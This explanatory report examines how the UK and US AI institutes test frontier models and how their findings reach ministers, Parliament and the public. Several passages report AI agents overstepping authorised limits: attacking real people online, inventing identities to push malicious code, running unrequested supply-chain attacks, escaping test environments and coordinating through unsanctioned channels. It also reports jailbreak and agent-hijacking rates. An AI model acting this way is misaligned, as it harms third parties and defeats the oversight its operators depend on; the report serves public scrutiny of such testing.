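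AISI's fullest account of how named models behaved came from a test that went wrong. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, during a hacking test, AI agents (models that can carry out long tasks on their own) had tried to deceive and attack real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to the Australian news site Cyber Daily.

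AISI gave figures that readers could check against each other. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs an agent went beyond what AISI had authorised, and staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. AISI did not name the five models used in the other 44 runs in its post, but on these figures none of them did anything unauthorised.

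One in five is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's normal rate of misbehaviour. The runs were not independent, since one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI also set up some of the tasks wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI could not tell when an agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that the exercise was fictional.

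In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases an agent had nearly succeeded, and that stopping it had depended on people being careful.

AISI also disclosed its own mistakes. It had given the agents open internet access, asked for tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It promised to tighten controls and review past tests for similar behaviour, and said it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

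The technical report accompanying the post was 35 pages long, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI then published a post on its new security measures on 1 October and another on the causes of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October.

AISI had less choice about disclosure here than it has after an ordinary test. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and AISI had to warn GitHub and the people affected, some of whom could have made the incident public themselves. Still, AISI named two companies' models in an unflattering report within seven days of discovering the problem. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whatever their terms, did not prevent quick disclosure in this case.

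AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in simulations, where no real person could be affected. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra, tested before release with OpenAI's cyber filters off, completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In these supply-chain attacks, the model tampered with software that others depend on. The result is a warning about how a powerful model may behave inside a laboratory or testing centre, but it does not give the rate for the version customers use, which has the filters on.

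AISI published that result on 28 September, again after the model's release had started. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI publishes much more about Chinese models than about the American ones it tests under its agreements. The two joint reports of 2024 are its only published evaluations of specific American models. NIST's list of the centre's publications up to June 2026 includes no later ones. The list omits a report on a Chinese model, so it may omit others, but an official evaluation of a leading American model would probably have attracted wide attention.

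By contrast, since September 2025 CAISI has published, alone or with AISI, four reports on Chinese models, all of them open-weight. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first, which covered three models from DeepSeek. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

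When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

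A member of Congress could read those figures and ask a company why it uses DeepSeek. But the press release gives a combined 8% rate for American models, with no separate rate for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, evaluates a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and reports scores for seven named models on eight benchmarks. It also compares censorship across languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

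NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) was the most detailed report on methods. It included scores on nine benchmarks, the computing limits for several tests, the hardware used, and an uncertainty range for each overall score. Staff chose all the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the tests on which the Chinese model did badly. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which used some nonpublic tests, put the gap at about eight months.

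Legislators would also want an independent check on an American developer's claims. The report does include scores for named American models. On CAISI's set of difficult hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. But the American models are included for comparison, and CAISI used versions already on the market. The scores don't show what testers found when a company gave them an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

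There are reasonable explanations for the difference. CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, so it has not promised DeepSeek or Moonshot confidentiality. The president's AI Action Plan also directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Commercial rivalry also plays a part. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the first DeepSeek report to declare that "American AI dominates". Still, the reports include results that favor Chinese models. The 2025 report found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but the 2026 report found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

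Even the reports on Chinese models have become narrower. The evaluation of V4 Pro has no results on censorship, jailbreaks or hijacked agents, all of which the first DeepSeek report covered. Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda.

CAISI made those omissions on 1 May, before the order that attracted the most attention. According to a letter to the White House from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's summary of the story named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials and said CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

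The halt was not complete, because in July CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The assessment reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. Officials have not explained why it was published, but the centre may have had permission because the model was Chinese or because the British were involved. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

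CAISSI still publishes guidance. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, written with the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The next month it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone with a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). These documents can help Congress understand how to test a model, but they contain no evaluations of particular models.

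Scale AI, a private company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has published some results instead. It worked with the centre on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were about 50% accurate overall, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. The centre did not publish its own evaluations of the models alongside Scale's results.

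### What the developers publish

Developers are the other public source of the institutes' findings. A company may describe them in a blog post or in a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and risks that it publishes at release. These accounts often come out before the institutes publish anything, and they sometimes cover models the institutes never publish on. But the company decides which findings to include and how to describe them.

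Often very little of the testing is published. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, it said that AISI had received early access to the model but did not say what AISI had found. A government body's involvement sounds reassuring, but readers could not tell from the announcement whether the results were.

Anthropic and the institutes both published accounts of the same tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two accounts can be compared directly. Anthropic announced the upgraded model on 22 October 2024 in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*. In one sentence, the company said that the British and American institutes had jointly tested the model before release. In the next, it said that its own evaluation for catastrophic risks had found its existing safety standard appropriate.

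Both statements could be true, but someone who read them together might easily have concluded that the institutes had endorsed the decision. Four weeks later the institutes reported that their testers had routinely got past the model's safeguards, and warned against reading the results as a verdict on safety. Anthropic was announcing a product, and the weakness was common across the industry, so the company was not hiding anything unusual. Still, an MP who relied on the announcement would have missed the finding most relevant to legislation.

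Companies sometimes publish more detail than the government does. In September 2025, CAISI reported that its work with AISI had led to security improvements, but it left the details to the companies. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI explained that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on a customer's behalf. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the product was using for that customer. CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

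That account is more useful than many official ones because it describes the flaw, how serious it was and how long the company took to fix it. It also reflects well on OpenAI. Companies have good reason to fix a flaw before describing it, since an earlier account could help attackers. They have much less reason to publish a finding that they disputed or decided not to act on, and neither institute publishes a list of the flaws it has reported to developers.

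## What do ministers and officials learn that the public does not?

Officials know far more than the public about the flaws that AISI reports to developers. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which cites the department's annual report. AISI's staff work for the government, so the government already has the details. It is less clear how much of this reaches ministers, because neither government routinely publishes its briefings. The evidence consists of official announcements, press reports of varying quality and two letters from 2026.

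### The routes inside the British government

AISI can most easily reach the ministers of its own department, DSIT, but it has also had a direct link to the prime minister's office. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still listed her in both jobs in July, the month Andy Burnham replaced Starmer. The prime minister could therefore hear about a test from someone who had helped to run the institute, without waiting for a department to summarise it.

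Leung has not said publicly which results she passed on. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she worried that technology was moving faster than "institutions like governments that have to respond". Better briefings might not have relieved that worry, because it was about how slowly governments act.

AISI also works with other parts of government. Its criminal misuse team and the Home Office jointly research crimes including fraud and the creation of AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, as a partner in assessing frontier models. AISI has also published a post about its joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which defends British networks.

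Few of these announcements specify what information ministers and officials receive. A Home Office official on a joint research project, for example, may see everything AISI knows about an unreleased model, or only the data for that project.

| Route | On the record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| AISI to DSIT ministers | The technology secretary cited AISI's result for a named model | That ministers see results for most models |
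| AISI to the prime minister | An AISI executive advised Starmer, and the directors wrote to Burnham | That either route carried detailed test results |
| AISI to the NCSC, Home Office and defence scientists | Joint research and shared work | That partners see full reports on unreleased models |
| CAISI to other US agencies | Their evaluators may take part in tests | That they receive the written results |
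| CAISI to the commerce secretary | CAISI works under his direction | That he reads individual evaluations |
| CAISI to the White House | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources | That its findings shape decisions there |

By September 2026 Burnham had given Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, a seat at the Cabinet table. That month Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also be a source of solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

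A Cabinet Office spokesperson told reporters the same day that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release, but gave no results. AISI published its findings on Astra's unsanctioned attacks a few weeks later, on 28 September. Ministers could have seen them in the meantime, but there is no public evidence that they did.

### What ministers took from the Mythos tests

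The best evidence that ministers receive results for named models is an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos. In it, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". The main finding on at least one named model therefore reached two ministers within a week of its announcement.

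Nothing in the letter suggests that Anthropic objected, but it had little reason to, because it had itself announced that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking. A result that embarrassed the developer would be a better test of how freely ministers can speak.

Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, also told businesses that frontier model capabilities were "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". AISI's measure is narrower and tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The ministers' previous sentence was about cyber abilities, but a reader who remembered only the figure would think that AI in general was becoming twice as capable every four months.

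AISI published its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, so ministers were probably quoting an estimate before the public could examine how AISI had made it.

The ministers also omitted two qualifications. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI had stressed that it ran the tests under controlled conditions, with explicit instructions and access to the target already provided. A criminal attacking a well-defended company would not have those advantages. AISI had also found that Mythos did better with more computing power, so its scores might understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. The first qualification makes the danger seem smaller and the second makes it seem larger, so the omissions don't show that ministers were exaggerating.

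AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos. According to the blogger thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI had found a substantial gap between that version and the final one by May, so the ministers' warning was, if anything, too mild for the finished model.

The result did little to change the government's advice. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and sign up for the NCSC's warning service. They acknowledged these were the same measures the government recommended against traditional attacks. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar appeal in the Financial Times at the same time. The timing suggests that the ministers and the NCSC had coordinated,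 although neither has described how. Ministers seem to have used the Mythos result mainly to make familiar advice more urgent.

### The directors' letter to the prime minister

On Saturday 28 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could outpace humans' ability to control it. He quoted the warning to MPs on Monday.

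Their main subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They wrote that this "has come a lot closer in recent months" because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They judged that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They also knew of no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times.

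The directors also warned that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If they are right, a government that waits for proof before acting will probably act too late.

The fullest press account of their evidence is in the business magazine Inc. Russia. The directors drew on three years of AISI research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. The figures in that account come from the two companies:

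- Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of its research work involved substantial use of AI, but the company had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.
- An average OpenAI researcher managed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. In September the agents' work, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

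These figures are good evidence that the companies are handing a lot of work to AI. They are weaker evidence that AI research is speeding up, because six days of an agent's work may be worth much less than six days of a skilled researcher's. Anthropic had published its 26% figure in September, so Burnham did not need a confidential briefing to learn it.

Partial automation worried the directors too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems as checkers. Mistakes that the checkers miss could then affect the next generation of models.

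The directors acknowledged that they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. Progress might slow because of shortages of computing power or new training data, or because AI still struggles to interpret ambiguous results. Much of the data also relied on the developers' own assessments. Burnham kept the directors' main caveat when he quoted the letter to MPs.

None of this press coverage mentions a score from AISI's own tests of a named model. The directors' judgement about safety techniques presumably draws on the institute's long record of defeating safeguards, but the coverage doesn't connect the two. An MP who wanted to challenge the judgement would need to know which tests it rested on and how the newest models did in them.

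AISI may not have had results for all of those models, so ministers may not know everything the companies know. The directors told Burnham that companies use their strongest systems internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments risk learning about these systems' abilities late. AISI had still not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 that autumn.

The letter was probably always meant for the public as well as the prime minister. Burnham asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it was online a day after its date. Directors who expect publication choose their words with companies, allies and journalists in mind. Any blunter advice, or advice about particular models, would probably have gone to the prime minister separately.

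Burnham also told MPs that AI tools had enabled the recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some services offline. His office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI, and that investigations were continuing. Burnham added that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That information came from the NCSC's records of real attacks, not from AISI's tests. Without the underlying numbers, MPs could not tell whether he meant a handful of attacks or hundreds.

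The same day, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can make decisions for the whole Cabinet. The new committee could give AISI regular access to senior ministers, and a test result that now stays in one department might reach several. But Downing Street did not say in its announcement whether AISI would report to the committee or attend its meetings.

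The committee is unlikely to make the findings more public. Governments normally keep Cabinet committee papers confidential for many years, and the Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for ministerial communications, including committee proceedings. Officials must still weigh the public interest before using that exemption.

### Washington's routes and classified testing

CAISI formally reports through NIST to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who directs its work on testing, according to NIST. Other agencies can also learn about results through CAISI's interagency task force, TRAINS. Their evaluators regularly give feedback through it, and those who take part in a test can learn what a model did without waiting for a report.

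CAISI's agreements allow for classified tests, but NIST did not disclose in its May announcement how many CAISI had run, on which models, or who had read the results. Officials have not explained why they need classified tests. The likely reason is that evaluators can't judge a model's answer about a nuclear weapon without knowing the correct one, which is secret. Even the question may reveal what the government considers important.

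Only people with security clearance and an official need for the information would normally see the results of such a test. A cleared official at the Energy Department might learn exactly which parts of a model's answer were right, while an uncleared official at NIST might learn only that there was a concern. Officials could write an unclassified summary of the overall result, but someone with the authority to release it would have to approve it.

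The British government has made no equally clear public statement about classified testing at AISI. But its case for creating the institute relied partly on secret knowledge, so some of the work is probably classified.

The shift of influence towards the White House also involves the intelligence agencies. In May, thezvi described a struggle between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should oversee the most powerful models. By October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chaired the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. His position does not prove that he now receives CAISI's results, but he coordinates AI policy and is used to working with classified information that most of the public will never see.

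A columnist argued in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the real purpose of the secret testing framework was to give the government a head start. Early knowledge of a model's hacking ability could help the government plan cyberattacks as well as defences. This is one writer's interpretation, but it would explain why officials might keep a result secret even when the developer was willing to publish it.

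### Has a result for one model changed a decision?

In Britain, no decision on the public record was clearly based on the test of a single model. The open letter about Mythos comes closest, but it was a warning, and its advice was not new. Burnham's November announcements followed a letter about the whole industry and came days after a cyberattack on a government department, which may have influenced him more than the letter did.

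The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times, which said AI seemed "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office in July, and Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get his full attention. But Burnham had brought his AI minister into Cabinet meetings by early September, so he was already paying the subject some attention.

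British ministers can also make few decisions based on a test result, because they cannot refuse a licence for a model. They can warn the public, spend money on defences, change how departments use a product, or phone the company. A private call might be the most effective of these, but it would leave almost no public record. Burnham's office disclosed that he had pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what they were seeing in their own research, but not what they told him.

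The Trump administration had the legal power to impose export controls, which restrict supply to foreigners, and in 2026 it imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. If test results ever decide what a government does, this was a likely case.

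Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but the site described it as the result of a fight among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. Fall was not on Politico's list of the officials who first weighed in, which Transformer repeated, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. CAISI was also only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

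This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and CAISI's influence is hard to see from outside. Lutnick or the national cyber director may have read its results and used them in arguments without mentioning the centre. But CAISI's findings are also largely missing from what companies publish. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing new, the companies may have left its findings out, or officials may have classified them.

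## What can the UK Parliament find out?

AISI can give ministers a test result within days. MPs and peers have to ask for one, and a minister or an official acting under a minister's direction usually answers. Parliament has several ways of asking, and since 2024 its committees have tried most of them. They have learned a good deal about which models AISI can test and much less about what the tests found.

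### Ways of asking

Any MP or peer can put a written question to the government, and the answer goes on the public record. The Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct for ministers, tells them to refuse information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest, and to judge this in line with the Freedom of Information Act. A minister can therefore refuse an MP for the same reasons an official could refuse a member of the public, such as commercial interests or national security. A member of the public can complain to the Information Commissioner about a refusal, but the Commissioner has no say over answers in Parliament, so MPs sometimes make freedom of information requests themselves.

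Ministers can also volunteer information in a statement. MPs can question the minister straight after an oral statement, but not after a written one. If ministers stay silent, the Speaker can allow an urgent question, which brings a minister to the Commons the same day.

Select committees have more time and stronger powers. A departmental committee examines the spending, administration and policy of one ministry and its public bodies, so AISI falls within a committee's remit. The committee can summon witnesses and demand documents. But it cannot compel a minister to attend, enforce a summons abroad, or order papers from a department headed by a secretary of state. The last limit matters most here, because AISI's test reports and its agreements with developers are departmental papers.

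Officials who appear before a committee follow Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, which Parliament has never approved. Under the rules, officials speak on behalf of their ministers. They should be as helpful as they can and withhold information only in the public interest, but the government does not promise committees its internal files, working papers or confidential advice to ministers. If an MP asked how a named model had done in a test on biological weapons, AISI's director could decline to answer and refer the question to his minister.

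Committees can also take evidence in private and agree with a department which passages to leave out of the published transcript. This would suit a test result that is commercially sensitive for a few weeks before a launch. It suits highly classified material less well, because departments rarely give that to an ordinary select committee. MPs cannot quote private evidence in a report, or put it to the company in a public hearing, unless the committee decides to publish it.

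Developers' confidentiality agreements are a weaker obstacle than they might seem. Parliamentary privilege, which rests on the Bill of Rights of 1689, stops British courts from holding witnesses liable for what they tell a committee. Anthropic, for example, could not win damages over an AISI official's answer to an MP's question at a committee hearing. But it could stop giving AISI its models, which would probably worry AISI more than a lawsuit.

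### Calling for papers, and the committee that sees secrets

The House of Commons as a whole can demand government papers by passing a motion called a humble address. MPs did so in February 2026 to get documents about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. They agreed that any papers whose release could harm national security or international relations would go to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), a group of MPs and peers who can read secret papers.

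The government also removed other material. In May the ISC's deputy chair, Jeremy Wright, complained that ministers were redacting documents for reasons the motion did not allow and withholding some altogether, according to Nation.Cymru's *Ministers accused of putting ‘obstacles’ in way of truth over Mandelson files* (2026). Darren Jones, the minister responsible, replied that the government had followed precedent in removing junior officials' names and other personal data, and that it would never publish raw information from security vetting. Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog* reports that the ISC made final decisions on 337 documents but said ministers had no authority to withhold a vetting file.

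MPs could use a humble address to demand AISI's testing agreements. The Mandelson case suggests they would need to settle in advance what ministers could remove from them. The obvious dispute would be over commercial secrets, which don't fall under national security or, usually, international relations. The government has a majority, so such a motion normally passes only when ministers give way or enough of their own MPs rebel.

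The ISC's ordinary remit does not appear to cover AISI. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with other intelligence and security work that it and the prime minister list in a memorandum. The original memorandum dates from 2013, ten years before AISI existed, and lists parts of the Cabinet Office, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. The committee has complained that the list omits newer security teams in other departments.

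Unless the government has since added AISI to the ISC's remit, the committee can examine the testing only through AISI's partners. The committee oversees GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, so it could ask what the NCSC had learned from AISI about a particular model. It could not oversee AISI's decisions about what to test or publish. The Commons could still use a humble address to have AISI papers sent to the ISC, as it did with the papers on an ambassador's appointment.

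### Which companies let AISI in?

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI* (2024). The companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier to provide them. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and report the developer's reasons. That suggests the MPs either did not have the names or did not feel free to publish them.

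Greg Clark, the committee's chair, repeated the call to name the companies in a press release that Wired-Gov carried. But Parliament was about to dissolve for the 4 July election, so his committee could not follow up on its recommendation. The new Labour government does not appear to have published the names.

Google had announced that AISI had early access to Gemini 3. On 2 January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same access to their latest models. Narayan, then a junior minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and said that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

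The security reason is hard to follow, because disclosing whether Meta had given AISI a model would reveal nothing about how to misuse it. The commercial reason is stronger, because AISI depends on the companies' goodwill and a plain list would embarrass any company missing from it, although the 2024 committee wanted that embarrassment.

Ministers proved readier to talk about access when it was good news.

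| Date in 2026 | What Parliament asked about | What ministers said | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Early access to four companies' latest models | No running commentary | A yes or no for any company |
| 28 April | Independent assessment of dangerous systems before anyone builds them | AISI had tested over 30 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The models and the results |
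| 20 May | Cyber risks and a bill on cyber security | AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before release, and with Anthropic on Mythos | Which companies "all" included |
| 16 June | AI and national security | AISI had Mythos and Fable before release and used them to identify risks | Which risks |

In April, Narayan told MPs that AISI had tested more than 30 models, the same total AISI had published in December. Either the institute had tested very few models in the four months since or, more likely, the department had reused an old number. In March, when asked whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan had replied mainly by describing AISI's role.

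The May remark is in a Commons transcript on the website Westminster Brief, and the June one is from a Lords exchange on AI and national security. In both cases Anthropic had already publicised the models, so ministers may have been following the companies' announcements. If so, MPs and peers were learning what the companies had agreed to make public.

Parliament also heard AISI's testing cited as a reason not to license AI. On 25 February Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. Narayan named one law, on automated decisions, and said regulators mostly checked compliance after release.

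When she pointed out that AI had no approval regime like the one for medicines, he replied that AISI assessed models before release and helped developers reduce the risks. His answer was reasonable, but peers could not judge whether this testing was a good substitute for licensing without knowing what the testers had found and how the companies had responded. The committee reported in September that regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a dangerous one, and that developers dealt with AISI voluntarily, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

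### The minister's fullest answer

Narayan disclosed the most on 8 July, at a Business and Trade Committee hearing on AI and the workforce. The transcript is *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, noted that AISI cannot force companies to hand over models and concluded that it was not testing any. Narayan corrected him, saying that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

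Maynard asked whether that meant all the models or only some. Narayan did not know about the first generation, but said that AISI had evaluated all the recent "core frontier models" from the three companies. This was most of the answer he had refused to give in January. He did not mention xAI or Meta. An MP might have concluded that AISI lacked the same access to their models, but Narayan did not say so.

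Maynard then asked about the quality of the tests. He said that for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI had been unable to verify that the final configuration was effective, and that for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had produced only interim results because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models. He said the evaluations were in the companies' safety cards and offered the committee "further detail on the pretty full set of evaluations" that AISI had carried out.

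Both men could have been right, because AISI may have run nearly all its tests and still had too little time to be sure of the results. MPs couldn't tell, because the minister had referred them to documents written by the companies. The detail he offered could have settled the question, but the committee does not appear to have published any since.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had said earlier in the session that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan did not confirm or deny this. When Maynard later complained that Britain got only a second look at new models, Narayan insisted that it had "a first look at the models well before deployment". Within two months, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

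Maynard also quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, a report AISI and the science department helped write, which warned that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan said this was one of several scenarios and "pretty low-probability", though serious enough to prepare for. He gave no figure and cited no AISI test results to support the estimate. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that by 30 November the prime minister had read MPs the AISI directors' warning that AI could outpace human control.

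### Two months to get a meeting

The same committee had asked in July to meet AISI. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had replied that week, but offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. "This was not a trivial request," Byrne wrote, adding that the committee needed the evidence to finish its inquiry. He wanted an answer by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

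The prime minister changed in July, and at the end of that month AISI's own test agents attacked real people and organisations online. These events might explain a few weeks' delay, but they hardly explain why nobody could confirm a meeting. MPs would also have wanted to ask AISI about the attacks.

The NCSC had responded more quickly to a different committee. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), on frontier AI models, is dated 25 June, and the centre replied on 16 July. A letter is easier to arrange than a meeting, so the comparison is rough. Other MPs had to wait until 2 September, when the Treasury Committee published the reply.

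De Zoete's reply to Byrne was public before the end of September. In the passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He also said that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic. Byrne's letter of 7 September had asked only for a meeting, so de Zoete either volunteered this information or was answering a separate question.

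AISI's director told a committee chair which model AISI had and which it lacked, information the minister had refused to give in January. But reporters had already revealed the loss of Mythos 5.1, and the quoted passages contain no results for Astra. They also don't cover whether AISI had asked for Mythos 5.1 or expected to receive it later.

### What the minister volunteered

Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was partly about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. She asked what the government made of the incident, what companies had to report, whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and how confident ministers were that developers tested their models robustly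 before release. She gave him until 18 September to reply and promised to publish his answer.

Three days later, on the day of Byrne's complaint, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, on the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. It was frank in places, reporting that agents had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and that hundreds of them had coordinated for several days through a channel they were not meant to have. Some had tried to get real people to act for them. Narayan also told MPs that AISI's own agents had had internet access "by design" and that the institute was now tightening its controls.

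He also used AISI's research more carefully than his colleagues had in their letter to businesses in April. He said the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

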